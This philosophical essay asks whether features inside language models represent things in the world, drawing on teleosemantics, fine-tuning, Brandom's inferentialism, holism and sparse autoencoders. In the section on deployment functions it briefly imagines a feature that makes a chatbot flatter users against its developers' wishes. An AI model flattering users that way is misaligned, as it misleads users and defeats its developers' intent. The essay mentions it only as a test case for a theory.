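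When applied to pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict tokens, both approaches seem to imply that features represent words. The lighthouse feature is sensitive only to tokens. Raising the probability of "beam" improves the model's prediction if "beam" comes next, whether or not there is a lighthouse. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, therefore concludes that features in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, or facts about which words occur together.

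In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) describes a case where predicting text correctly means getting a fact wrong. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard and most still write "Warsaw". If a model completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", the resulting sentence is false, but pretraining would reward the answer because it matches what most people write.

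The argument from the loss is incomplete, though. The loss determines what counts as success for the whole model, but a part may contribute to that success by carrying information about something else. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet eyes don't represent descendants. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) likewise distinguishes a model's proximate function of predicting tokens from further functions that it performs by predicting them.

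Their clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that showed whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they edited the activations to switch a piece's owner, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Tracking the board helped the model predict moves, so its activations plausibly acquired the function of carrying information about the board.

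The example has a weakness. The moves so far completely determine the position, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a summary of the text, and the two always match in a legal game. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves regard games as special because of their fixed rules, and they expect pretraining to produce functions that reach beyond language only in limited domains.

### What fine-tuning adds

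Developers usually fine-tune a chatbot after pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings, and further training changes the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that success now depends on how the world is:

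1. A state represents something if it carries information about it and exists because carrying that information helped the system succeed.
2. People write about the world they live in, so text carries information about the world, and a model trained on text can carry it too.
3. Fine-tuning for truthfulness rewards a model for answers that fit the facts.
4. States that help the model give such answers persist because of the information they carry about the facts.
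5. So those states represent things in the world.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) draws a related conclusion about belief. A pretrained model's states might represent things without truth being the standard they have to meet, but fine-tuning can turn them into beliefs by selecting them for helping the model answer truthfully.

The third step is the weak one. If the people who rank answers all wrongly believe that a certain lighthouse still has a keeper, training will reward the model for saying that it does. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's features towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly objects that a language model's training history gets its connection to the world from human raters. According to Cojocariu, teleosemantics earned its credibility by explaining animals whose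 ancestors had to find food and escape danger. If such an animal is wrong about food, it goes hungry regardless of what anyone believes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people also borrow reference from others. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from other people, but our thoughts are still about uranium. This shows that an indirect connection can be enough for reference, but not which standard fine-tuning applied. To find that out, we can vary the facts while holding the raters' beliefs fixed, and then do the reverse. If rewards change only when the beliefs do, training selected for agreement with the beliefs, even if most of them were true.

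By that test, the answer depends on the kind of feedback. Raters who judge from memory reward what they already believe, but if they look up the answer, their beliefs depend much more closely on the facts. When a training program runs the code a model has written and rewards it for passing tests, the reward doesn't depend on a rater's beliefs at all. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention models that control robots and learn from images, movements and whether an action succeeded. The objection about borrowed connections is much weaker for these models. A single model may go through several of these kinds of training, so its features need not all have the same kind of content.

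Anyone who thinks the standard is human beliefs also has to explain why it isn't the reward model's score or the truth. The score is what changes the chatbot's weights, and an answer can score well without any rater approving of it. Shea's account gives a reason not to identify the function with the score. A rat that has to swim until it finds a submerged platform gets its feedback from the unpleasantness of swimming, but the function of its behaviour is to reach the platform. By the same reasoning, though, the function could be to give a true answer, and a rater's approval could be only the feedback. The answer then depends on whether truth or approval systematically explains the rewards.

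### Functions from use

Features might get their functions from the purposes for which people make and use language models. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that a system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training consisted only of predicting tokens. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

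Nobody intended the lighthouse feature to do anything, since nobody knew it would exist. The abstract's answer to this objection is the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. On this view, the minerals' function was to form the plates, because doing so helped achieve that purpose. The proposal also suits interpretability researchers, who usually want to know how a component affects the tasks people use a model for now, regardless of what training rewarded.

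The main objection is that these intentions, like a teacher's, already have content. For this reason, Shea allows for functions that come from design but sets them aside when explaining where content originally comes from. A defender could coherently accept that features have content only in the derived way that maps and thermometers do, but would then have to give up on explaining a feature's content without relying on anyone's thoughts.

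The proposal also has awkward results for particular features. If one company uses a model to answer questions about coasts and another uses the same weights to write fantasy stories, the same activation could be an error for the first company and not for the second. A feature that makes a chatbot flatter its users, against its developers' wishes, would have no deployment function, because it contributes nothing to what they deployed the chatbot to do. It would therefore get no content from this source, though researchers who want to predict failures have good reason to ask what it represents.

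### Correspondence between structures

A map represents a town partly because distances between marks on the map match distances between places. No mark has to become active when its place is present. Theories of structural correspondence explain some mental content in the same way, by matching relations among internal states to relations among things in the world. Williams applies these theories to language models, where researchers have found such matches. For instance, the activations for colour words in BERT and similar models are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with words for similar colours close together.

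A match alone shows very little, because any five activations of different sizes have the same order as five kings by date of birth or five lighthouses by height. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match, meaning that later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the ones in the world.

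Some evidence supports the first condition. Merullo and colleagues identified a vector that a model adds in certain layers when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed "China" or "Somalia" could produce "Beijing" or "Mogadishu", respectively, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* emphasizes attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. These heads compute how closely pairs of vectors align, which makes relations between vectors available to the rest of the model.

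The second condition is harder to test, since the arrangement of words in text resembles the arrangement of things in the world. Williams suggests using cases where the two differ. For example, "Sydney" probably occurs with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, although Canberra is the capital. Researchers could change a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance more.

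Chen and colleagues have done part of this experiment. They pushed two models' activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, which made the models worse at naming a city's country. Pushing towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. Williams notes that Chen and colleagues didn't make the matching change to word statistics. They also scored answers by whether they were true, though both models had only been pretrained, and success for such models means giving probable tokens.

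Structural correspondence can explain how a state gets its content from its place among other states, without relying on what triggers it. But Williams takes the standard of success from the model's training, so we have to settle the earlier dispute about what training selected for before we can tell which correspondence matters.

### Copies, hand-set weights and coincidence

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a being, Swampman, that forms when particles collide by accident and is an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman talks and acts as Davidson would. But Swampman has no history of evolution or learning, so if content depends on such a history, Swampman's brain states have no content.

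Someone can easily vary how a network gets its weights, by copying a file of trained weights, working out suitable weights by hand, or getting the same weights from a random number generator. The table shows what each theory implies about the features.

| What content depends on | Copied file | Weights worked out by hand | Same weights by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers alone | same as the original | same as the original | same as the original |
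| Past selection or learning (Dretske, Millikan) | same, if copying preserves the history | only what the maker's purposes give it | none |
| Stabilised or designed outcomes (Shea) | same, if the history or the design carries over | derived from the designer | none until learning stabilises something |
| Deployment | whatever its use gives it | whatever its use gives it | none until someone uses it |
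| Exploited structure, with success set by training (Williams) | same, if the history carries over | none, unless something else sets the standard | none, for the same reason |

The copied file is the most important case in practice, because companies run many copies of a model at once and hardly any user deals with the machines that did the training. A theory that denied content to copies would deny it to nearly every model in use. Historical theories can avoid this, since the copy has its features because of what those features did in the original. Typing in the weights from a printout would also count as copying, whereas working them out from scratch would count as designing. But if learning has to take place in the individual system, as Dretske's account of recruitment suggests, defenders of that account must treat the model and its copies as one system in order to grant the copies content.

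Identical weights reached by chance, like the randomly generated Pythia weights above, are a harder case for historical theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main replies. Millikan and Neander hold that our intuition about Swampman is mistaken, much as people in 1700 might have mistakenly thought that something other than H₂O could be water. Papineau replies that Swampman might have thoughts, but that teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen.

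Papineau's reply works less well for small networks. A generator that picks each of three weights at random from −1, 0 and 1 will produce (0, 1, 0), the weights the threshold unit learned for "red", once in 27 attempts on average. Anyone with a computer can make such a unit, so the case need not be hypothetical. The historical theorist has to agree with Millikan and Neander that a unit made this way has no content.

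That answer is easier to accept once we separate two things we might want content to explain. The weights explain why a network gives a certain output now, and both networks have the same weights. Only a history explains why a network has weights that suit its task. The trained unit responds to red things because doing so led to fewer corrections during training, while the other unit does so only by luck. Content that depends on history can explain why the weights suit the task, but it doesn't help predict what the network will do next.

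### Old features with new effects

Fine-tuning often builds on what is already in a model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning strengthened existing mechanisms or added simple "wrappers" around existing abilities. So a feature that pretraining produced for one purpose might later serve another.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) may have found an example in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning. The fine-tuned model often backtracks, writing something like "Wait" and trying another approach. They gave both models the same reasoning texts and recorded their activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. For each model, they then subtracted the average activation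 at comparable points throughout the texts, which left a direction associated with backtracking.

Strengthening the original model's direction made the fine-tuned model backtrack much more, about as much as strengthening its own direction did. Neither direction made the original model backtrack. The original model's direction did not simply raise the score of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that only the fine-tuned model uses to start backtracking.

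This doesn't quite show that the triggers stayed the same. The two directions were closely related but not identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. It is also hard to say what triggers the original model's direction, because it was active in many contexts where no backtracking followed and sometimes inactive when backtracking did. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model, and they think the direction is one of several that contribute to backtracking.

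Researchers can use crosscoders to look for reuse more widely. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a score of about 0.5 marks a feature that the original and the fine-tuned model share. But a standard crosscoder gives each feature a single activation for both models, so it can't show that the feature's triggers stayed the same after fine-tuning.

A developer can guarantee that fine-tuning won't change how a feature responds to any text by freezing the weights that come before it and training only the later layers. This works because the feature's activation depends only on the input and those earlier weights. The feature's effects may still change completely.

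Suppose a developer does this to the model with the lighthouse feature, training it to warn drone pilots about tall structures on the coast. The later layers come to use the feature for these warnings because it is active on lighthouses and on water towers on headlands. Its activation on water towers was an error in pretraining, where it led the model to predict words such as "beam" that didn't follow, but it is correct for the warnings. If content depends only on triggers, the feature's content hasn't changed. On Millikan's theory it has, because the later layers' success in using the feature now depends on different conditions.

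The feature may also keep its old function. Penguins' flippers descend from wings used for flight, but under theories that define function by recent selection, their only function now is swimming. If the later layers no longer use the lighthouse feature to predict "beam", it has lost its first function in the same way. If they still do, it has two functions, and its activation on a water tower is a mistake under the first but correct under the second.

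## Why sorting things reliably may not be enough for meaning

Even if training gave the lighthouse feature the function of indicating lighthouses, so that its activation on a water tower is a mistake, the feature might only sort inputs. A smoke alarm makes a mistake when burnt toast sets it off, but few people think it has a concept of fire. Brandom argues that a response counts as applying a concept only if something follows from it, and that learning the response doesn't guarantee this.

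### Labels and descriptions

The argument has six steps:

1. To apply a concept to a thing, in the most basic sense, is to describe it.
2. To describe a thing is to classify it in a way from which something further follows.
3. A system can sort things reliably, even infallibly, although nothing follows from its sorting them that way.
4. So reliable sorting is not enough for applying a concept.
5. Learning a response changes how a system came to have it, but does not by itself give it any consequences.
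6. So learned sorting is not enough either.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars wrote in 1958 that words describe objects, rather than merely label them, only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications".

Brandom uses an imaginary wand to argue that sorting things reliably is not enough for meaning. Someone tells you that a light on its handle goes on whenever you point it at something grivey. You find that speakers, doorknobs and cats are grivey, while microphones, window shades and dogs are not. With the wand, you can apply the word "grivey" without mistakes. But you don't know what you have found out about the cat, because nothing else follows from its being grivey.

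Suppose you have to clear out an attic where every box has a red, yellow or green sticker. At first you know only that boxes with the same colour sticker have something in common. Then you learn that the owner put red stickers on boxes to throw away, green ones on boxes to keep and yellow ones on boxes that still need sorting. The stickers are still on the same boxes, but you now know what to do with each box, and you can understand the stickers as descriptions. Here the consequence of a description is an action, but it can also be another classification. If you classify something as a raspberry and as red, you can also classify it as ripe, and then you have a reason to eat it.

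The parrot that squawks "That's red" is like the person with the wand. It responds to the right things, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet" or as ruling out "That's green". Brandom concludes in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* that nobody can have just one concept, since having a concept involves knowing how to get from it to others. By this standard, the threshold unit that learned to respond to red things does not have the concept of red, however accurate it is, because it has no other responses that this one could support or rule out.

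The wand example is less conclusive than it looks, because it concerns what a person understands. The stickers had a meaning and were more than labels even before you learned what they meant, because the owner was already using them to decide what to do with the boxes. Similarly, a researcher who knows only what activates a feature may be unable to tell what it means, but the feature could still mean something. What follows from its activation might depend on later parts of the network that the researcher hasn't examined.

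### Circumstances and consequences

The British philosopher Michael Dummett divided the use of any expression into two parts, the circumstances in which it is right to apply it and the consequences of applying it. The model for this was the logician Gerhard Gentzen's definition of words such as "and" by two kinds of rule:

- Introduction: from P and from Q, infer "P and Q".
- Elimination: from "P and Q", infer P, and likewise infer Q.

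The introduction rule for "and" gives the circumstances for using the word, and the elimination rule gives the consequences of using it. Dummett extended this distinction to other words. In one of his examples, which Brandom quotes, a badly taught logic student can sort arguments into valid and invalid ones, much as someone might sort poems into sonnets and other poems. The student sorts perfectly but has missed the point of the word "valid", because the student doesn't realise that accepting a valid argument's premises gives you grounds for accepting its conclusion.

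Two claims can also be appropriate in the same circumstances but have different consequences. Brandom compares "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". If the use of "foresee" is tidied up slightly, a speaker is entitled to make one claim exactly when entitled to make the other. But only the first implies that the speaker will live long enough to write a book. The second is only about the speaker's present outlook, so it can be true even if a bus kills the speaker tomorrow.

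Features could differ in the same way. Suppose that in all of a model's training stories, a bridge is closed whenever a character says so, because the characters never lie or make mistakes. One feature is active in these passages and raises the probability of words about traffic jams and detours. Another is active in the same passages and raises the probability that the character will turn back. An automated label based on what activates them would be the same for both, perhaps "passages about closed bridges". But judging by their effects, one feature seems to be about the bridge and the other about what the character believes. If both became active in a new story where a character wrongly says the bridge is closed, the first would make the model's predictions about traffic worse, while the second would still help it predict what the character does.

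The scores researchers give to trigger descriptions therefore have a limitation that better scoring would not remove. In the bridge example, a description could predict both features' activations perfectly and still miss the difference between them.

### Whose inference is it?

We can learn a good deal from a parrot that doesn't understand what it squawks. Brandom explains this by distinguishing what follows from a statement from what follows from someone's making it. If John reports that a traffic light is red, we can infer from what he said that the cars facing it should stop, and from his saying it that he has a clear view of the light. What he said could be true even if he had not been there to see it, and we can use it as a premise in our own reasoning.

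The parrot's squawk also lets us infer that something red is nearby and that the light is good enough to see it. But we can infer this only because the squawk reliably correlates with red things, as a photocell's signal could. In Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, the parrot's response means nothing to the parrot but can mean something to us, as a change in a measuring instrument does.

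Researchers often use features as instruments in this sense. Suppose a program records which features are active while a model reads a million documents, and a researcher uses the lighthouse feature to find the documents about lighthouses. When the feature is active, the researcher infers that the document mentions a lighthouse, and therefore that it probably mentions the sea. Both inferences could be good even if nothing inside the model follows from the activation.

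When a researcher describes a feature as "text about lighthouses", English speakers can infer that it concerns buildings that stand near water and warn ships. Those inferences come from the English word "lighthouse". To find out whether the feature has similar consequences in the network, the researcher would have to study what it does there. A number such as "feature 4417" would tell us less, but it would not suggest consequences that nobody has checked.

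Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore (2001) point out in *Brandom's Burdens*, a review of one of Brandom's books, that it is ordinarily rational to believe a room is hot if a thermometer reads 105 degrees, even though thermometers don't work on the sun or near absolute zero. An instrument's reliability depends on what it is measuring and in what circumstances. A feature that picks out lighthouses in news reports might likewise fail on poetry, so a researcher should test it on the kind of text it will have to sort.

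A feature's success as an instrument is not evidence that it describes anything. The random network's "Stark" feature could be a good instrument for finding the word "Stark". A lighthouse feature could be equally good at detecting lighthouses whether it affected every later layer of the model or none.

### Labels that refer without describing

A defender of causal theories could accept all this and reply that a label can still be about something. A number on a museum shelf refers to a particular vase, even though we can't learn from the number what a vase is. The word "grivey" might refer to a property in the same way. If so, a feature could be about lighthouses without having any of the consequences that would make it a description.

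Fodor and Lepore hold that to have a concept of something is to be able to think about that thing, and that an account of inference has to build on an account of reference. They argue that we can't explain good inference without appealing to truth, because a good inference is one that preserves truth, and truth depends on how symbols relate to the world.

Brandom lets us call labels a kind of concept, perhaps to include animals, infants, parts of our brains or complex computer programs, as long as we don't then draw conclusions that hold only for descriptive concepts. A researcher who says that a model has a "lighthouse concept" because one of its features is active on passages about lighthouses may be using the word in this wider sense. It would then be a mistake to conclude that the model treats lighthouses as buildings or can reason about them.

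This concession narrows the disagreement, since Brandom's argument is about describing and leaves open whether something that only sorts can refer. But a theory of reference still needs to explain how a label can be wrong, and in ordinary cases the explanation involves what people do with the label. If the owner of the attic puts a red sticker on a box of family photographs, the sticker is wrong because boxes with red stickers go to the dump and the owner wants to keep the photographs. A museum number on the wrong vase is wrong because the staff use the numbers to find things. "Grivey" has no such use. If the wand's light went on for a dog, we could call that an error only if something other than the wand settled which things are grivey.

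A label seems to need some use before it can be wrong, but that use need not involve inference. A toad's prey detector triggers snapping, and on theories like Ruth Millikan's this is enough to make the detector's response to a pellet an error. Someone who accepts such a theory can say that a feature represents lighthouses because of its effects on the network's predictions, without saying that it describes anything as a lighthouse.

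### Keeping both sides

Fodor and Lepore also object that Brandom relies too much on inference. Many philosophers who explain concepts in terms of abilities think that to have the concept of a dog, a person must be able both to infer that a dog is an animal and to apply the concept to dogs when conditions are good. Fodor and Lepore complain that in Brandom's account the applying part "more or less drops out in favor of the inferring part". An account that left out application altogether would imply that someone could fully understand "red" by learning that scarlet things are red and red things are coloured, without being able to pick out anything red.

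Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, rejects that version of the view. Inferentialism is the theory that explains content by inferential role, meaning what entitles us to apply a concept and what follows from applying it. It comes in three strengths:

- Weak inferentialism: a sentence would mean something different if none of its inferential connections were as they are. Nearly everyone can accept this.
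- Hyperinferentialism: inferences from sentences to other sentences are enough to fix what a sentence means. Brandom accepts this for logical words such as "and", but finds it very implausible for words such as "red".
- Strong inferentialism: content depends on inferential connections in a broad sense, which includes connections between what people perceive, what they say and what they do. This is Brandom's own view.

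In Brandom's example, people in some culture regard white as the colour of death and avoid white things. Seeing something white is a circumstance in which they apply their word for white, and avoiding the thing is a consequence of applying it. Neither the seeing nor the avoiding is a sentence, but by using the word they endorse the step from one to the other. On this account, the ability to recognise white things is part of what the word means, but only as connected to a consequence.

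A theory that considered only consequences would be as one-sided as a theory that considered only triggers. Brandom illustrates this with "AWOL", the military term for being absent without leave. Someone who knew that a soldier who is AWOL is liable to arrest, but not what makes a soldier AWOL, wouldn't understand the term. Steering experiments can be one-sided in the same way. If a researcher increases a feature's activation and the model starts to write about ships and fog, the feature might be about lighthouses, harbours or bad weather at sea. To distinguish these, the researcher would also need to know what normally activates it.

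Two-factor theories divide meaning into reference and conceptual role. Reference depends on how a state is connected to things in the world. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, explains conceptual role as the part a representation plays in an agent's perception, thought and decisions. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet, but people who didn't know this drew different conclusions from the two phrases, so the conceptual roles differ. Words with the same conceptual role also seem able to differ in reference. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. The word "water" could play the same role in thought there as on Earth but refer to a different liquid.

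A two-factor theory would most obviously take a feature's triggers as evidence of what it refers to and its effects as evidence of its role. The two bridge features would then have the same triggers but different roles. But the theory also has to explain how the two factors fit together. Suppose a feature is active on lighthouses but makes the model continue as if the passage were about churches, with bells, altars and choirs. Saying that the feature refers to lighthouses and has the role of a church concept only restates these observations. It doesn't tell us whether the feature is a faulty lighthouse detector or a faulty church detector.

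Strong inferentialism deals with this more directly, because it holds that the step from circumstances to consequences can be right or wrong. Going from a lighthouse to an altar is a bad step. We can also describe the lighthouse feature's activation on a water tower as a bad step, from a water tower to a raised probability of "beam". A theory of triggers alone could not identify any mistake here.

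Suppose a feature activates on a water tower and raises the probability of "beam". Considering both what activated the feature and what it did shows that something went wrong, but not whether the mistake was in the activation or its effect. If the feature is about lighthouses, it shouldn't have activated on the water tower. If it is about tall structures on the coast, it activated correctly, but it shouldn't have raised the probability of "beam" without evidence of a lamp. We would need a further reason to choose between these contents. The feature's training history might supply one, as might its place among the model's other features. For example, a separate feature for tall structures would make it more likely that this one is for lighthouses.

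### If every consequence counts

Appealing to a feature's place among other features leads to the best-known objection to inferentialism. Holism about content is the view that what one state means depends on its relations to many or all of the others. Fodor and Lepore have long argued that inferential theories lead to an unworkable form of it. Applied to a neural network, the objection runs as follows:

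1. A feature's content depends on all its inferential connections, direct and indirect.
2. In a trained network, nearly every feature is connected with nearly every other, at least indirectly.
3. So a change to any connection changes the content of nearly every feature.
4. Each step of training changes a great many connections.
5. So hardly any feature has the same content before and after a step of training.

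Suppose the lighthouse feature raises a ship feature by 0.5 for each unit of its own activation, and the ship feature likewise raises a harbour feature by 0.4. If the effects multiply, the lighthouse feature raises the harbour feature by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If one training step then changes the second connection from 0.4 to 0.41, the lighthouse feature's effect on the harbour feature becomes 0.205, even though what activates it and its own connection to the ship feature are the same as before. If all of a feature's effects contribute to its content, the lighthouse feature's content has changed.

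The conclusion would be awkward for interpretability. A researcher couldn't say that training had made the lighthouse feature more accurate, because the later feature would have different content. Two models could share a concept only if they were exactly alike. Fodor and Lepore (2007) raise the same problem for people in *Brandom Beleaguered*. They ask how anyone could tell someone else that it is raining if the meaning of "raining" depended on all the inferences a speaker draws with it, since no two speakers draw all the same ones.

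Theories that base a feature's content on its triggers don't make that content entirely stable either. If content depended on the exact set of inputs that activate a feature, a training step that changed the feature's response to a single borderline passage would change its content. But the change would affect only features whose triggers had changed, whereas under holism it would spread to the rest of the network.

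An inferentialist can reply that content needs only to stay similar. In the example, the lighthouse feature's effects on ships and harbours were (0.5, 0.2) before the update and (0.5, 0.205) afterwards. The cosine similarity between these lists is above 0.999, so we might say the feature has almost the same content as before.

Fodor and Lepore reply that this assumes what it is supposed to explain. Brandom and the physicist Ernest Rutherford might both say that electrons are subatomic particles, but they share that inference only if they mean the same by "subatomic" and "particle", and those words also get their meanings from inferences that the two may not share. When we compared the network's two lists, we assumed that the second number in each was an effect on the same harbour feature. If the harbour feature's content had changed too, we would first have to show that its old and new contents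 were similar enough, and so on.

Fodor and Lepore quote Brandom's response that we can compare people without first comparing meanings. For example, Rutherford and Brandom both make the noise "electron" in response to lightning, and both avoid touching a bare piece of metal after saying that a large current is flowing through it. Fodor and Lepore answer that Rutherford might have been speaking Latin, that one noise can have two meanings, and that we already assume people have thoughts and intentions when we use words such as "apply" and "avoid".

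Their reply is weaker against networks. Two checkpoints of one model usually have the same list of tokens, so a computer can compare their features' effects on each token's probability. The comparison doesn't require knowing what any token means or treating the model as applying or avoiding anything. Ambiguous words are still a problem, since a feature for riverbanks and one for savings banks might both make "bank" more probable. This is less serious if the comparison covers thousands of tokens, because only one of the features would be likely to make "loan" more probable. Researchers can therefore measure similarity of role, but they would still have to assume that similar effects on tokens amount to similar content, and Brandom admits that comparing noises does not establish shared meaning.

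Another reply is Dummett's molecularism, which holds that content depends on only a limited group of inferences. The group might include the inference from "lighthouse" to "building" but not the one from "lighthouse" to "fog". A change in how strongly the lighthouse feature raises "fog" would then not change the feature's content.

Philosophers have usually drawn this line by distinguishing analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, from synthetic truths, which also depend on the world. "Bachelors are unmarried" is the standard analytic example. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody had explained the distinction without going in a circle. Fodor and Lepore add that the distinction is especially hard for an inferentialist to use. If an inference counts because it holds in virtue of meaning, then it depends on that meaning and can't explain it.

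Brandom's examples make it harder to separate inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that depend on facts about the world. They include material inferences, which are good because of their content rather than their logical form. If Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, we can infer that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and if we see lightning, we can expect thunder. Fodor and Lepore accept that the first inference might hold because of what the words mean, but they object that thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology. If understanding a word required knowing all such inferences, they say, "only God has any concepts". They similarly object to Brandom's remark that a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than other people do. They think the metallurgist has the same concept but knows more about tellurium.

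The size of a feature's effects in a network is a poor guide to its meaning. A lighthouse feature may raise the probability of "fog" far more than that of "building", because stories about lighthouses mention fog more often than they mention that lighthouses are buildings. If we ignored every effect below some minimum size, we could keep the effect that seems incidental and discard the one that seems to belong to the concept. Such a cut-off would help researchers compare features, but it wouldn't show which effects make a feature a lighthouse feature.

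The third reply bases meaning on the inferences a person ought to draw, rather than the ones they actually draw. Two people who reason differently about electrons could still have the same concept if the same standards apply to both. Fodor and Lepore don't think this helps much. If one person thinks it is right to infer "animal" from "dog" and the other doesn't, they seem to disagree about the standards too, and we then have to ask which standards count.

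This reply may be more useful for networks if a feature's function can provide the standard. Training gave the lighthouse feature some of its effects because they lowered the loss, and a small change in a later connection doesn't alter that history. On this combined theory, the feature's content would depend on the effects it is supposed to have, so the content could stay the same through many small updates. The theory would still face every difficulty about deciding what training selected for, but it wouldn't imply that each update replaces nearly all of a model's contents. Of the three replies, this one and the appeal to similarity seem more promising for networks than the search for a special group of inferences.

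### Do separately labelled features count against holism?

Sparse autoencoders produce long lists of features, and researchers describe each one without mentioning the others. This might seem to refute holism and support atomism, the view that a unit can have its meaning regardless of which other meaningful units exist.

In earlier work, Grindrod and colleagues argued that language models suggest a holistic picture of word meaning, because they place words with similar meanings near each other in a space of many dimensions. On this picture, the closeness of "king" to "queen", "prince" and other words captures its meaning. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) considers a challenge to this picture from the features that sparse auto-encoders (SAEs) find. These features suggest that the vector for "king" may be a sum of features such as "masculine", "royal"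 and "leader". The word's meaning would then come from its parts and need not depend on its distance from other words.

One argument for this alternative is that an SAE rebuilds a model's activations by adding features together, so the features must be parts of the activations' meaning. Grindrod responds by imagining that you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would look the same, so you could rebuild a large number of words from a smaller set of strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. Similarly, an SAE's ability to rebuild a vector from certain pieces doesn't show that the pieces are units of meaning, though people can interpret many of them, which is some evidence that they are.

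The features often don't look like parts of meanings. Grindrod found four features of a small one-layer model that were noticeably active on "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. One responds to forms of the word "grow", one to verbs ending in "-ing", one to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and one to verbs about the body. The "grow" feature reached about 45% of its maximum activation, and none of the others went much above 15%. Together the features reflect something about how the word works in the sentence, but the "grow" feature already contains nearly all of the word's meaning.

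Sparsity is part of the reason that the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not be basic parts. An SAE with separate features for "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green" has to activate two of them for a blue square. An SAE with room for six features can instead learn one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle", and activate only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but its features are further from being basic parts. Similarly, an SAE with a separate feature for "Lily" may also learn a feature for women's names other than "Lily". Some SAEs have as many as 34 million features, far more than there are words to account for.

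Grindrod concludes that features are not the parts that make up word meanings, and that they can join words in a single network of similarities. Grindrod thinks the SAE method does suggest atomism, because it produces a flat list with one label per feature and gives little information about how the features are related. But the method would produce such a list whether or not the features' contents depended on one another, because a language model labels each feature separately from its top passages.

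Some experiments also suggest that features are less separate than the lists imply. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found clusters of features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B that tend to be active together, especially in small SAEs. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues looked at which features are active together and found groups for countries and for relations such as "capital city". Changing a country group and a relation group at once produced answers that combined the two changes. This fits holism, but an atomist can accept it too, since units with independent meanings could also occur together and combine.

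Grindrod's network of similarities also addresses the problem of changing contents. Two models represent a word in the same way to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both, so they can represent "lighthouse" similarly even if their spaces have different dimensions. Adding features to the network raises a difficulty, because there is always another direction between any two, and a network with endlessly many features would be hard to make sense of. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect anything meaningful halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. This seems right for that pair, but it relies on our intuitions about meaning. People can interpret the regions that Clarke and colleagues' clusters map out, which is some reason to think that positions between closely related features may have their own meanings.

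Even if Grindrod is right, this is not the holism that Brandom's argument requires. Similarity works equally in both directions, so "red" is as close to "coloured" as "coloured" is to "red". Inference often works in only one direction. If something is red, it must be coloured, but a coloured thing need not be red. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences and may be close neighbours, yet applying one to a cup of tea rules out the other. A map of similarities could show that a feature belongs with others about the coast without showing that anything follows from its being active. To show that, we have to look at how one feature's activity leads to another's and decide which of these transitions count as inferences.

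## What would count as an inference inside a network

A language model usually rescales its activation vector before a layer uses it, which keeps the vector's length about the same. Every active feature therefore slightly weakens the others. If the vector has a length of 10 and a feature for lighthouses adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it, the rescaling reduces everything else by about 2%, including a feature for soup. Ablating the lighthouse feature would reveal this effect, but the effect would not count as an inference from lighthouses to soup.

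Features affect one another constantly, so a theory that bases content on inferential role has to distinguish inferences from other effects. Four requirements might do this, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The feature has some effect on the output.
2. The effect fits the proposed content. A lighthouse feature should make "beam" more probable, but not "altar".
3. Later features use it as a premise, so that it supports conclusions together with other active features.
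4. Its use is sensitive to error. If the feature activates on a water tower, the model's predictions should suffer, and correcting the activation should improve them.

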